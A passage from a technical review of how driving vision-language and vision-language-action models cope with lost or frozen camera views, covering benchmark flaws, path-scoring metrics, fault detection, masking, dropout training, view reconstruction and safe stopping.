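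If these are mostly yes-or-no questions, always giving the opposite answer would score about 85. The scores of InternVL3-78B (91.1), GPT-4o (89.4) and Gemini 3 Pro (87.3) would then be only slightly better than that of a constant answer. GPT-4o's score fell to 42.7 when it saw only one view, which could mean that it switched from "yes" to "no" on many questions. Liu and colleagues take the 76.5-point gap between InternVL3-78B and the lowest models as evidence that following objects across cameras is a core difficulty. They may be right, but the scores in this category can't establish it until someone publishes how often each answer is correct.

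Grouping questions by their correct answer and scoring each group separately would help, because models with the same overall accuracy can differ within the groups. Gangisetty and colleagues did this for yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. Two small open models, PaliGemma and SmolVLM, both had an overall accuracy of 66.7%. PaliGemma was right on 67.8% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 65.8% of those whose answer was "no", while SmolVLM was right on 43.8% and 85.8%, respectively.

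The planning questions show most clearly that some questions don't need several views. Ten models scored above 95 on planning with only the front camera, and nine of them beat the 95.9 that people scored with all six. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a robotics model from NVIDIA, scored 97.0 on planning but only 12.1 on object tracking. Liu and colleagues attribute the high planning scores to general knowledge about driving. This explanation is probably right, but it weakens their claim that the benchmark as a whole depends on several views.

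An earlier benchmark, *DriveAction* (2025), has the same problem with driving decisions. GPT-4o chose the right action in 88.8% of cases with full information, 86.5% without the images, and 81.0% with neither the images nor the accompanying language information. A model can therefore answer such questions almost as accurately without any camera images.

The way the researchers chose the clips is part of the problem. Their filter was applied to whole clips, so a question about a lane-change clip may still concern something straight ahead. The filter also did not use the side and rear views. If the neighbouring lane was empty, a model that assumes an empty lane will be right.

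The researchers estimated what share of the questions in each category needs more than one view, and found that models score lower in categories where that share is higher. They could use the same labels to split the front-only results. Scores should then fall on the questions that need other views and stay the same on the rest.

### What a run without images would add

MVDriveBench has no text-only baseline like DriveBench's, so nobody can tell how much of a front-only score comes from the front image. With that baseline, a tester could calculate how much of the benefit of seeing survives:

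share kept = (front-only score − no-image score) / (six-view score − no-image score)

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.4 with six views and 52.4 with only the front view, a drop of 17 points. How much of the benefit from images comes from the front camera depends on the model's score without images. The front camera would account for only 12% of the benefit if that score were 50, and 57% if it were 30. If GPT-5.5 scored 75 without images, all six cameras together would add only 5 points.

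*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) has a design that driving benchmarks could copy. It compares accuracy on traffic questions with and without the video, includes three language models that can't process images, and filters out questions that can be answered from the text alone. It keeps one vision-language model out of the filtering and uses it only to test the result. This matters because a filter built on some models' lucky guesses would lower those models' scores more than others'.

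There is also no front-only score for people. If people also scored about 79 with only the front view, GPT-5.5's small loss would be much less suspicious.

### Views left out, not broken

The front-only test simulates a car with one camera rather than a six-camera car on which five have failed. Liu and colleagues say they provided only front-view input, but they don't say whether this was a full-size video or the usual grid with five dark cells. A full-size video could show the road ahead in more detail than a grid cell, which might offset some of the loss from removing the other views.

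They also don't give the prompt. A model told that it has only the front view can reason about what is missing. If the prompt still describes six views, the model may try to use a rear view it wasn't given. GLM-4.1V-9B's planning score rose from 29.0 to 85.9 when it lost five views, which looks more like trouble with the six-view input or the answer format than an improvement in driving.

The scoring also has no separate category for abstentions, so some of the large drops may reflect sensible refusals.

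*Seeing Across Views* (2025), a benchmark for robots, includes a single-camera test limited to four tasks that one image could still settle in principle. It leaves out tasks that no longer make sense with one camera, such as matching an object between two views. This is the right design for measuring how much extra views help, but a test of failed cameras also needs questions from the excluded tasks, with "cannot tell" as the correct answer.

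### Captions and the driving simulator

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments, neither of which removed a camera. In the first, they turned the six-view videos into written descriptions and had models answer from the text alone. Every model did worse on cross-view consistency. The descriptions probably lose the exact positions and timing needed to follow an object between cameras. But they still contain information from all six views, so this experiment can't replace a run without visual information.

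In the second test, the specialist models drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves. MiMo-VL-7B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B had the best question scores in this group and also did well on safety, scoring 0.90 and 0.89. The link between good answers and safe driving is tentative because there were so few models and Alpamayo-R1-10B was excluded as an outlier.

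Of the five specialists, these two models also lost the most points in the front-only test, 9.5 and 8.4, while the others lost between 1.6 and 4.5. A model that makes good use of its side and rear cameras can lose more points when they are removed.

### Removing particular cameras

*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) also compared the front camera with all six, but only for Qwen2.5-7B. It used multiple-choice questions built from nuScenes labels. The last column gives the model's results when it received each set of six images as a single picture.

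| Question type | Front only | Six views, separate images | Six views, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 18.7% | 27.5% | 38.0% |
| Positions | 41.5% | 45.9% | 46.3% |
| Timing | 21.6% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| Order of events | 32.0% | 24.4% | 39.6% |

In the first two columns, the model puts events in order better with only the front camera than with all six. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra views act as noise. But the model received 16 frames from each camera, or 96 separate images in all, and may have struggled with so many. When the views were joined into one picture, six cameras gave better results than the front camera on all four types of question. A tester who compares different numbers of cameras should therefore try more than one way of presenting the views, because the result may otherwise reflect the input format more than the missing views.

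In the withheld-camera test by Javadov and colleagues, the median model's accuracy was 27.9 points higher with the three cameras that included the evidence view than with the other three. All ten models showed a clear gap. Most questions in the underlying benchmark by Wang and colleagues concern the front, so much of this gap probably comes from losing the front camera.

No published test seems to remove a driving language model's cameras one at a time. Such a test would need little computing because it takes only eight runs of the same questions, one with all six views, six with a different camera disabled each time, and one with no images. Grouping the results by which camera shows the evidence would then separate the effect of losing a needed camera from that of losing an irrelevant one. The main obstacle is finding suitable questions, since the benchmark by Wang and colleagues has only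 about two whose evidence is in the rear view.

Even this design wouldn't fully separate reasoning from guessing. For that, the tester needs questions about objects that a neighbouring camera partly shows, such as a lorry at the edge of the rear image when the back left camera is dead. The tester asks each question twice, the second time with the strip of the rear image that shows the lorry also blacked out:

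use of neighbouring views = accuracy with the strip visible − accuracy with the strip blacked out

If accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the visible strip contributed 20 points. To check that the drop isn't caused by the black strip itself, the tester can black out an equally large strip elsewhere in the rear image, which should have little effect on accuracy.

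## Measuring the effect on the planned path

A made-up answer about the lane to the left does the most harm if the car then moves into that lane. Vision-language-action models output a path as well as text, so a tester can measure how the path changes when a camera view is missing. The usual scores can hide the change, because a planner that knows the car's speed and recent motion can often continue its path without using the cameras.

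### Scoring a path

An open-loop test compares the planned path with a human driver's recorded path. The most common score, often labelled L2, is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, typically averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. Testers usually add a collision rate, the share of planned paths that would hit another road user.

The distance score penalizes caution. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a camera fails, and the model brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, while the driver in the recording kept a steady speed. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the planned positions are 1, 4 and 9 metres short of the recorded ones, an average error of 4.7 metres. A model that held its speed despite the fault would have almost no error.

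The collision rate has a different weakness, which is that other road users follow their recorded routes whatever the car does. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, point out that earlier versions of the metric also kept the car's heading fixed, which causes errors in turns. They added a curb collision rate, the share of paths that cross the edge of the road, but standing still improves that score. When they set one planner's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its curb collision rate fell from 2.47% to 1.23%.

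Language models can also fail to output a usable path. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, explain that such cases normally drop out of both averages, so a model that fails on the hardest frames may look better. They therefore add a penalty:

adjusted error = (error with damaged images / error with clean images) × (1 + unusable paths / all samples)

The penalty is mild, since it raises the adjusted error by only 50% for a model that produces no usable path in half the frames. None of the six kinds of sensor damage tested removes a camera. Testers who do remove one should report the share of unusable paths separately.

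In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each mistake affects what its cameras show next. Many of these tests use the CARLA simulator and its driving score, which *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes as a product:

driving score = share of the route completed × infraction penalty

This score can also penalize caution. A car that stops safely halfway along the route after a camera fails gets 50%, while one that finishes the route with a penalty factor of 0.6 gets 60%.

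### Planning without looking

Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that some planners depended little on camera images when tested on nuScenes, where 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. They tested VAD, a camera-based planner without a language model, with and without information about the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration. They also tested two planners that receive no images. One continues straight at the current speed, and the other, Ego-MLP, is a small network that receives only the car's motion and a driving command such as "turn left".

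| Planner | Images | Distance error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at current speed | none | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | none | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with the car's motion | clean | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with the car's motion | all blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD without the car's motion | clean | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
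| VAD without the car's motion | all blank | 4.33 m | 7.63% | 3.81% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its distance error grew by only 9 centimetres when it was given the car's motion. Glare slightly lowered its collision rate, to 0.26%. A false speed worsened the planned path far more than any image fault did. Halving the speed value VAD received raised its error to 3.19 metres.

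The collision rate is a better warning sign than the distance, but it is based on few collisions. Within three seconds, VAD's planned paths led to a collision in 0.67% of frames with clean images and 1.21% with blank ones. Across the 5,119 usable frames, the number of collisions rose from about 34 to about 62.

The curb collision rate in the last two rows barely changes because opposite changes in turns and on straight roads nearly cancel out. Li and colleagues explain that without images or motion data, VAD tends to plan a cautious straight path, which helps on straight roads but fails in turns. One table in their supplement has the labels for straight driving and turns the other way round, but the overall averages fit only the explanation in the text. If the labels are switched to match the text, the rate rises from 9.1% to 17.6% in turns and falls from 3.1% to 1.7% on straight roads.

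Newer models that state their reasoning can also depend heavily on the car's past motion. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that reads four cameras. On 120 recorded clips, they removed one input at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the motion history shifted the path forwards or backwards about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had relatively more influence on sideways movement, so testers should report changes in speed and steering separately.

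A path that stays the same after a camera fails can also mean that the model wasn't acting on what the camera showed. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle ahead, 58.1% of the paths from Alpamayo-1.5 ran into the obstacle, although a simple classifier could detect it almost perfectly from the model's image features. Before blacking out a view that contains a hazard, the tester should therefore check that the hazard changes the path when the camera works.

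### Losing some cameras

*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) includes a small test of a planner called BridgeAD with only the front view. Its distance error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.22%. If the test used about 5,000 frames, collisions rose from roughly 5 to 11, so chance could explain much of the difference. With every image blank, the distance error was 2.76 metres and the collision rate was 1.83%.

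In *Lagrange*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the effect of losing a single camera. Their planner uses a vision-language model to encode the objects around the car, then searches for a path that avoids the risky ones. They compared its collision rate on nuScenes with those of UniAD and SparseDrive, a planner that tracks individual objects instead of building a full map.

| Planner | All cameras | One camera dropped | Ratio |
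|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.31% | 1.45% | 4.7 |
| SparseDrive | 0.28% | 2.30% | 8.2 |
| Lagrange | 0.25% | 0.58% | 2.3 |

Ji and colleagues dropped individual camera feeds at random, but their description of the test doesn't specify which cameras failed, for how long, or what replaced the images. They were also testing their own method, so someone else should repeat the comparison before readers rely on the ranking.

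The paper offers two explanations for Lagrange's smaller rise in collision rate: when a camera drops out, the network attends more to overlapping views, and it relies more on a signal computed from the car's motion and route. The first would be real use of the neighbouring cameras, while the second could be the same shortcut that VAD took. A run with every image blank would help distinguish between the two. If the collision rate stayed near 0.58%, the remaining cameras would be contributing little.

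UniAD's collision rate with one camera missing (1.45%) is higher than VAD's with no usable images (0.54%). The planners differ, and the two papers may also count collisions differently. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 0.62% for the official version of UniAD with clean images, twice the figure in the Lagrange comparison. Comparing changes within one paper is therefore safer than comparing rates across papers.

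The results also provide little evidence about other vision-language-action models. Ji and colleagues included one, OpenVLA-Car, in their comparison on clean images, where its collision rate was 0.85%, but left it out of the camera-drop test.

A frozen image can make a planner's collision score look perfect. Cercola and colleagues repeatedly gave the same frame to VaVAM, which plans from video without separate speed data. Its paths became too short to reach the obstacle, so none of them hit it. The unchanging images may have led VaVAM to plan as if the car were parked. Such short paths are no use to a car already travelling at 14 metres per second, so testers should report path length as well as collisions.

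### When the stated reason changes

Some vision-language-action models give a short reason for each path, which may help a tester understand why the path changed. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined the link between these reasons and the paths, using Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes. They degraded all camera views at once in eight ways: four strengths of noise, darkness, excess brightness and two densities of fog. None of these removes a frame or a camera, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a missing view.

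The path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the stated reason stayed exactly the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. However, the formula appears to combine the gaps at all 64 points of a path into one number. If so, the typical gap per point is the total divided by the square root of 64, or about 0.5 and 2.7 metres. These smaller values fit the other results better, since the paths from clean and damaged images were both about 2 metres from the recorded path on average.

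The usual distance score missed most of this movement. Under the heaviest noise, the stated reason changed in 52.7% of scenes, but the average distance from the recorded path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Two paths can be equally far from the recorded one and still lie on opposite sides of it. A missing-camera test should therefore also measure the distance between the paths planned with and without the fault.

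In one example, the model's stated reason changed from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping its lane because nothing needed attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the explanations sounded just as confident with damaged images as with clean ones. Checking for a changed reason flagged 64.7% of the larger path shifts, with false alarms in 10.2% of the other cases. This check needs a clean run for comparison, so it can be used in testing but not in a car with a failed camera.

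Damaged images could change the stated reason and the planned path separately, so the change in reason may not cause the change in path. Cercola and colleagues tested this more directly in Alpamayo-1.5 by swapping the reasoning text and leaving the other inputs alone. The swap changed the planned travel distance less than removing any other input did. A changed reason may therefore be a useful sign of trouble even if it doesn't cause it.

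### Driving with a failed camera

No one seems to have published a closed-loop test in which one camera of a surround-view set fails or freezes while the others keep working. In the simulator comparison by Liu and colleagues, every camera worked. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes camera faults in a CARLA driving agent, but that agent had only a front camera.

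*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent test, which also removes a model's only camera. It tests the smaller version of Impromptu-VLA on nuScenes recordings and in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous situations. The model receives one front image and a text prompt with the car's current state and its last three seconds of motion.

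| Measure | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance error on recordings | 0.311 m | 0.333 m |
| Simulator safety score (higher is safer) | 1.555 | 1.328 |
| Simulator collision rate | 76.6% | 79.3% |

The distance error rose by 7% and the safety score fell by 15%. He et al. conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision than the open-loop score suggests. They may be right, but the model crashed in about three quarters of the runs even with its camera working, which left little room for its driving to become less safe.

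Other results from the same test are erratic. Downsampling the image by 90% lowered the safety score by 31.5%, about twice as much as removing the image altogether, and shuffling large blocks of image features raised the score by 8%. The researchers suggest that the shuffling made the model more cautious. Differences of this size may also be partly due to chance, although the researchers averaged 30 runs of each scenario.

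One example shows the danger more clearly than the averages. The model slowed down for a stationary vehicle in its path when it had the image, but without the image it kept driving close to the route from the original recording, which had no vehicle there.

Models built without side or rear cameras give some idea of how losing those views could affect driving. *SteerVLA* (2026) attributes some of its model's closed-loop failures, such as failing to make way for an emergency vehicle, to its single front camera.

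Anyone who runs the missing test should also check whether the benchmark's scoring or controller could hide the effect of lost images. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes problems in Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short CARLA routes. Its comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still, so a model that stopped in the road after losing a camera could appear to drive smoothly. The default controller can also replace the model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so a car could follow the road even if its model received only black images.

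To measure the effect of a dead rear camera, the tester needs a route where the danger appears only in the rear view, such as a fast car approaching in the lane the model is about to enter. The tester should run the route with the camera working and with it dead, then repeat both runs without the danger.

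## Reducing the damage from a lost view

Before the images reach the model, ordinary software can check each camera and switch off any that has failed. The model can learn to work without that view, another network can try to fill it in, and the car can slow down or stop if too much is missing.

### Checking the cameras outside the model

Driving vision-language models often fail to mention a black image, but a few lines of conventional code can detect one. The table gives three basic checks.

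| Check | Raises an alarm when | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Brightness and contrast are both close to zero | A grey picture, static, or a covered lens with sensor noise |
| Repeated image | Successive pictures are identical or nearly so | A constant delay, or a frozen picture with changing noise added |
| Stale timestamp | The capture time is too far behind the car's clock | An old picture that software has stamped with the current time |

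A strict limit on brightness misses the capped lens, while a loose one can flag an unlit road at night. An exact match between images is a strong sign of a freeze, because sensor noise normally changes some pixels even when the car is waiting at a red light. Accepting near matches would raise alarms at every long stop.

*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) shows that such checks can react differently to the same fault. In one test, an attacker stopped a car's camera and repeatedly sent a single picture of a stop sign. The check for identical frames raised an alarm throughout the attack. The checks on the spread of pixel values and on movement between frames reacted only at the start and end, when the scene changed abruptly. A check of the camera's settings found nothing, because the researchers had given the fake frames the expected values.

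When a camera freezes on its last picture, the image doesn't change abruptly at first, so the checks for sudden changes would probably miss the fault until the camera recovered. If an alarm sounds only once, the system also has to treat the camera as faulty until there is evidence that it works again.

Sudden changes can have harmless causes too. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) lists day–night switching, exposure control and large objects in front of surveillance cameras. A car entering a tunnel or stopping beside a lorry would cause similar changes. Waiting for several bad frames reduces false alarms, but at 12 frames a second, three frames take a quarter of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres.

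The cause of a failure doesn't determine which check will catch it. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* lists heat and electrical overload as causes of both missing and altered images. In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), simple rules about the spread of pixel values caught some faults in a camera for field robots but missed another.

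Combining checks can help identify which part of a perception system has failed. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, do this by linking diagnostic information in a graph. In simulator tests on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, their method outperformed the baselines and needed very little extra computing. With surround cameras, one useful input would be whether neighbouring cameras agree about the objects where their views overlap.

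Testers also have to test the checks with realistic faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit with separate routines for repeating the last good frame and for delivering every frame late. A system that passes the repeated-frame test but fails the delay test still needs a working timestamp check.

### Telling the model which cameras work

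Once a check finds a dead camera, the simplest step is to name that camera in the prompt, but naming the damage had mixed effects on accuracy in DriveBench. The black or frozen picture also stays in the input, where it can still mislead the model.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, remove the picture's influence completely. Their method, MINT, is for robot arms. Each camera has an availability flag m, which is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The flag enters the model's attention, the step that decides how much weight each piece of input gets:

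attention weights = softmax(relevance scores + log m)

The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because log 1 is 0, a working camera's scores stay the same. Log 0 counts as minus infinity, so a dead camera gets no weight, and changing its pixels has no effect on the robot's actions. This works equally well for black, noisy and frozen images, as long as the outside checks set the flag correctly.

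Masking a camera doesn't make a model good at working without it. *See What Matters* (2026) took robot models trained with a wrist camera and an outside camera and tested them with the outside view masked. On one group of tasks, the ordinary model succeeded in 76% of attempts, while a version designed to pick out a small set of useful image features succeeded in 94%.

A model that answers questions probably needs both the mask and a written note that a view is missing. The mask would keep a frozen image from misleading the model, and the note would let it name the missing view. The mask alone may not be enough, because DriveLM-Agent kept giving its usual answers when Xie and colleagues zeroed its image features.

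### Training with views removed

Developers can prepare a model for a lost camera by removing views at random during training. For a question-answering model, they also have to change the training answer to an abstention when the remaining views lack the evidence to answer the question. If they remove the rear image but still reward "the car behind is turning left", they train the model to guess.

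Jiang and colleagues trained their robot models with all cameras in 60% of cases, without the wrist camera in 17%, without the outside cameras in 17%, and without any images in 6%. Most interruptions lasted until the end of the task, and the rest were short.

MAIL-Bench measures the effect of losing camera views in 900 simulated kitchen scenes covering 18 tasks, such as opening a drawer. A robot first tries each scene with every camera working. If it succeeds, it repeats the scene nine times, losing the wrist camera, both outside cameras or all vision at 30%, 45% or 60% of its original completion time. The overall score runs from 0 to 1. It averages the success rate with all cameras working and, for each of the nine interruptions, the share of those successes that the robot repeats.

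The table shows four versions of GR00T N1.5, a robot model from NVIDIA. The third and fourth columns give the share of successes that remained when a view was lost at the 30% point. The predicted images are MINT's temporary replacements for the missing view.

| Version | Success, all cameras | Wrist camera lost | Outside cameras lost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 0.246 |
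| More ordinary training, with predicted images | 53.2% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 0.351 |
| Training with missing views, no predicted images | 54.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 0.438 |
| Training with missing views, with predicted images | 54.4% | 45.7% | 50.4% | 0.462 |

Training with missing views improved the score more than predicting the missing images did. It added 0.111 when the model also received predicted images, while prediction added 0.024 to a model that already had this training. Success with all cameras also rose, so part of the gain over the original model came from more training. The full method raised the score of π0.5, the other model tested, from 0.257 to 0.349, but brought no clear benefit when the wrist camera failed early.

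Losing one wrist camera was often worse than losing both outside cameras. The original π0.5 kept 16.5% of its successes after losing the wrist view early and 34.0% after losing the outside views early, but which loss was worse depended on the task. When turning on a tap, it kept none of its 30 successes without the wrist camera and all of them without the outside cameras. When closing a fridge, it kept 70% without the wrist camera and only 9% without the outside cameras. The number of lost cameras is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and probably is for cars too.

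Blanking the input a model attends to most may train it more efficiently than removing views at random. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes a method that measures which input a robot model attends to most, then blanks it in some of the next training examples. The chance of blanking starts at zero, rises, and returns to zero before training ends. In a driving model, the blanked input might be the front camera or the record of the car's own motion, which some planners rely on more than their cameras.

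### What the RoboSense entries achieved

The 2025 RoboSense competition tested several of these ideas on driving questions, and *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One part of the competition built on DriveBench, with clean images in the first phase and damaged ones in the second. The rules let teams train on DriveBench itself (RoboSense Challenge, 2025), so their models may already have seen the same kinds of damage.

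| Entry | Clean phase | Damaged phase | Questions about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 42.5 | 43.7 | 81.7 |
| TQL (1st) | 63.4 | 60.4 | 100.0 |
| UCAS-CSU (2nd) | 66.1 | 56.8 | 99.0 |
| CVML (4th) | 59.4 | 52.9 | 90.4 |
| UQMM (5th) | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 |

The best entry beat the baseline by almost 17 points on damaged images. Kong and colleagues do not report scores by type of damage, so the results for lost frames can't be separated from those for fog or blur. The two phases used different question sets, which may be why the baseline scored slightly higher with damaged images than with clean ones.

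The winning team, TQL, joined the six views in a fixed order, trained on machine-written answers and damaged images, and combined several models' answers by voting. It did well on open questions but got 53.1% of the multiple-choice perception questions right in the damaged phase, against 78.6% for the baseline. UQMM trained on 15 kinds of damage, and Kong and colleagues say this made it better at identifying them, but its official score on questions about the damage was 30 points below the baseline's.

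The second-placed team's paper, *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (2025), reports average scores of 70.87% on clean images and 72.85% on damaged ones. Both are higher than the official scores, and the damaged-image average is 16 points higher. Different ways of averaging could explain some of the gap, since the damaged phase includes a category in which the team scored 99%.

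Yu and colleagues (team CVML) added text from the nuScenes labels to the prompt. The 96% they report under severe damage seems to be the score on multiple-choice questions about the damage itself, where one of their trial prompts got 96.15%. It therefore does not seem to measure how well the system answered driving questions with damaged images. The trial prompt marked the point where the road's edges meet in the distance, and it lowered the score on planning questions about the whole scene by 22.5 points.

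The labels added little to the team's overall score. Adding the object list and the boxes drawn on the images raised it from 56.9 to 58.2, while instructions for each question type raised it to 67.4. These are the team's own figures, and the official score was 52.9. Yu and colleagues found that the scoring software rejected a bare "A" but accepted "A" followed by the text of the option, so part of any gain from better instructions may come from the answer format.

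Giving the model a list of objects also creates a risk when a camera fails, because the team's prompt states that no other objects exist. In a real car, the list would come from the car's own sensors, so it would omit any vehicle that only the failed camera could have seen, and the model would be instructed to treat that vehicle as nonexistent.

### Reconstructing the missing view

The best-documented attempt to fill in a lost driving-camera view is *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which added a reconstruction step to two bird's-eye-view detectors that have no language model. The step works on the image encoder's features, so it doesn't need to generate an image and encode it again.

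1. During training, the system removes the features of randomly chosen cameras for both the current and the previous moment. The number of cameras varies between rounds of training.
2. It fills the left edge of a missing view with features from the right edge of the neighbouring view on that side, averaged over the two moments. It fills the right edge in the same way from the other neighbour.
3. It puts a learned placeholder in the middle, which makes up 76% of the view in the best version.
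4. A small network turns this patchwork into a full set of features.
5. The system compares the result with the real features and adjusts the small network to reduce the difference. It then trains the whole detector, using total loss = detection loss + 0.05 × reconstruction loss.

The system runs the small network only when a camera fails on the road, to supply the missing features. The table shows the detection score of PETRv2, one of the two detectors. With all six cameras, PETRv2 scored 0.398.

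| Lost camera | Original detector | With M-BEV | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.302 | 0.326 | 25% |
| Front left | 0.336 | 0.363 | 44% |
| Front right | 0.329 | 0.367 | 54% |
| Back | 0.218 | 0.321 | 57% |
| Back left | 0.351 | 0.369 | 39% |
| Back right | 0.354 | 0.373 | 43% |

Losing the rear camera did the most damage, as its wide field of view would suggest. With the other detector, BEVStereo, M-BEV recovered only 19% of that loss. Without the rear view, PETRv2's errors in locating the objects it detected rose sharply, while BEVStereo's barely changed. Much of M-BEV's benefit to PETRv2 may therefore have come from reducing these location errors rather than from detecting vehicles in the missing view.

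Tests by Chen and colleagues of each technique, alone and combined, support this. With one random camera missing, PETRv2 scored 0.312 on average. Training with removed views raised this to 0.337, and adding reconstruction raised it to 0.350. Reconstruction alone reached only 0.313. The paper gives the extra processing time as 0.6 milliseconds in one place and about 6 milliseconds in another, but either would be short enough for a car.

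The reconstruction is still a guess. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbouring cameras provide no information about the middle of a lost view, and small or distant objects there remained hard to detect. Training the network to match the real features on average also favours typical scenes. If the lane behind is usually empty, the network will tend to reconstruct something like an empty lane, even when a motorcycle is there. Later stages receive the reconstructed features in the same form as real ones.

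There is good reason to use reconstruction, since a detector also reports nothing in a gap left unfilled, and M-BEV at least finds more of the vehicles near the edges. But the system should disclose the reconstruction by marking each region as seen, inferred or unknown. The planner can then treat an unknown lane as possibly occupied, and the language model's answers can indicate when they rest on an inference. Developers can test the marking by switching off a working camera and checking how often the inferred objects were really there.

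MINT replaces lost camera views with predicted ones and withdraws predictions that look unreliable. If the wrist camera fails, it measures how the picture moved between the last two frames and continues that movement. If the outside cameras fail, it uses a world model, a network that predicts the next images from the robot's actions and the remaining view. The world model also predicts the wrist camera's image. MINT stops using the predicted outside views when the predicted wrist image differs too much from the real one, or after 64 control steps (3.2 seconds) at the latest.

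These safeguards have gaps. For the first 64 steps, MINT doesn't check whether the wrist view keeps moving. While MINT accepts a prediction, the robot model seems to receive it as an ordinary image, with no label to mark it as something between "available" and "missing".

Nobody has tested MINT on driving, and there are good reasons to doubt that its results would carry over. In a kitchen, most movement comes from the robot, so its own commands help predict the next image. On a road, other drivers can brake or change lanes at any moment. A car at 50 km/h also covers about 44 metres in 3.2 seconds. In MAIL-Bench, the robot is told about the fault at once, whereas a car would first have to detect it. The world model needs 9.2 GiB of extra graphics memory, and each prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as one GR00T N1.5 decision.

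A sensor that can still measure the missing region is better than any reconstruction. Liao and colleagues attribute the weak robustness of driving vision-language models partly to their reliance on images and text alone. A radar echo from the side of the car with no camera view would be evidence of a vehicle there, even if it couldn't show whether the vehicle was a van or a lorry.

### Slowing down or stopping

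If neither the remaining cameras nor other sensors cover the gap, the car has to drive in a way that doesn't depend on it. The time it takes to detect the fault then becomes part of the stopping distance:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 91 metres from 100 km/h. If the fault takes two seconds to detect, the distance from 50 km/h rises to 47 metres. A car that loses its front camera can therefore stop safely within the stretch of road it last saw clear only if that stretch was at least as long as the stopping distance and nothing has entered it since.

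The safest response depends on which camera fails, and it is not always to stop. A car that loses its rear camera on a motorway can no longer detect vehicles that might hit it from behind if it brakes hard. It is usually safer to stay in lane and leave a larger gap ahead, so that the car can brake gently. If the back left camera fails, the car should avoid moving left, but it can still pull over to the right.

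The vehicle's response to a lost view shouldn't depend on the language model alone. Yu and colleagues include driving rules in their prompt that instruct the model to slow down and wait when uncertainty is high, but this helps only if the model detects its own uncertainty. Software outside the model can reject any path that enters a region no working sensor covers.

A test of such a fallback needs its own measure of success. In MAIL-Bench, a robot that stops safely after losing a camera still fails its task. The tester should record whether the car reached a safe place, how long that took, and how often a false alarm made it stop when all its cameras were working.
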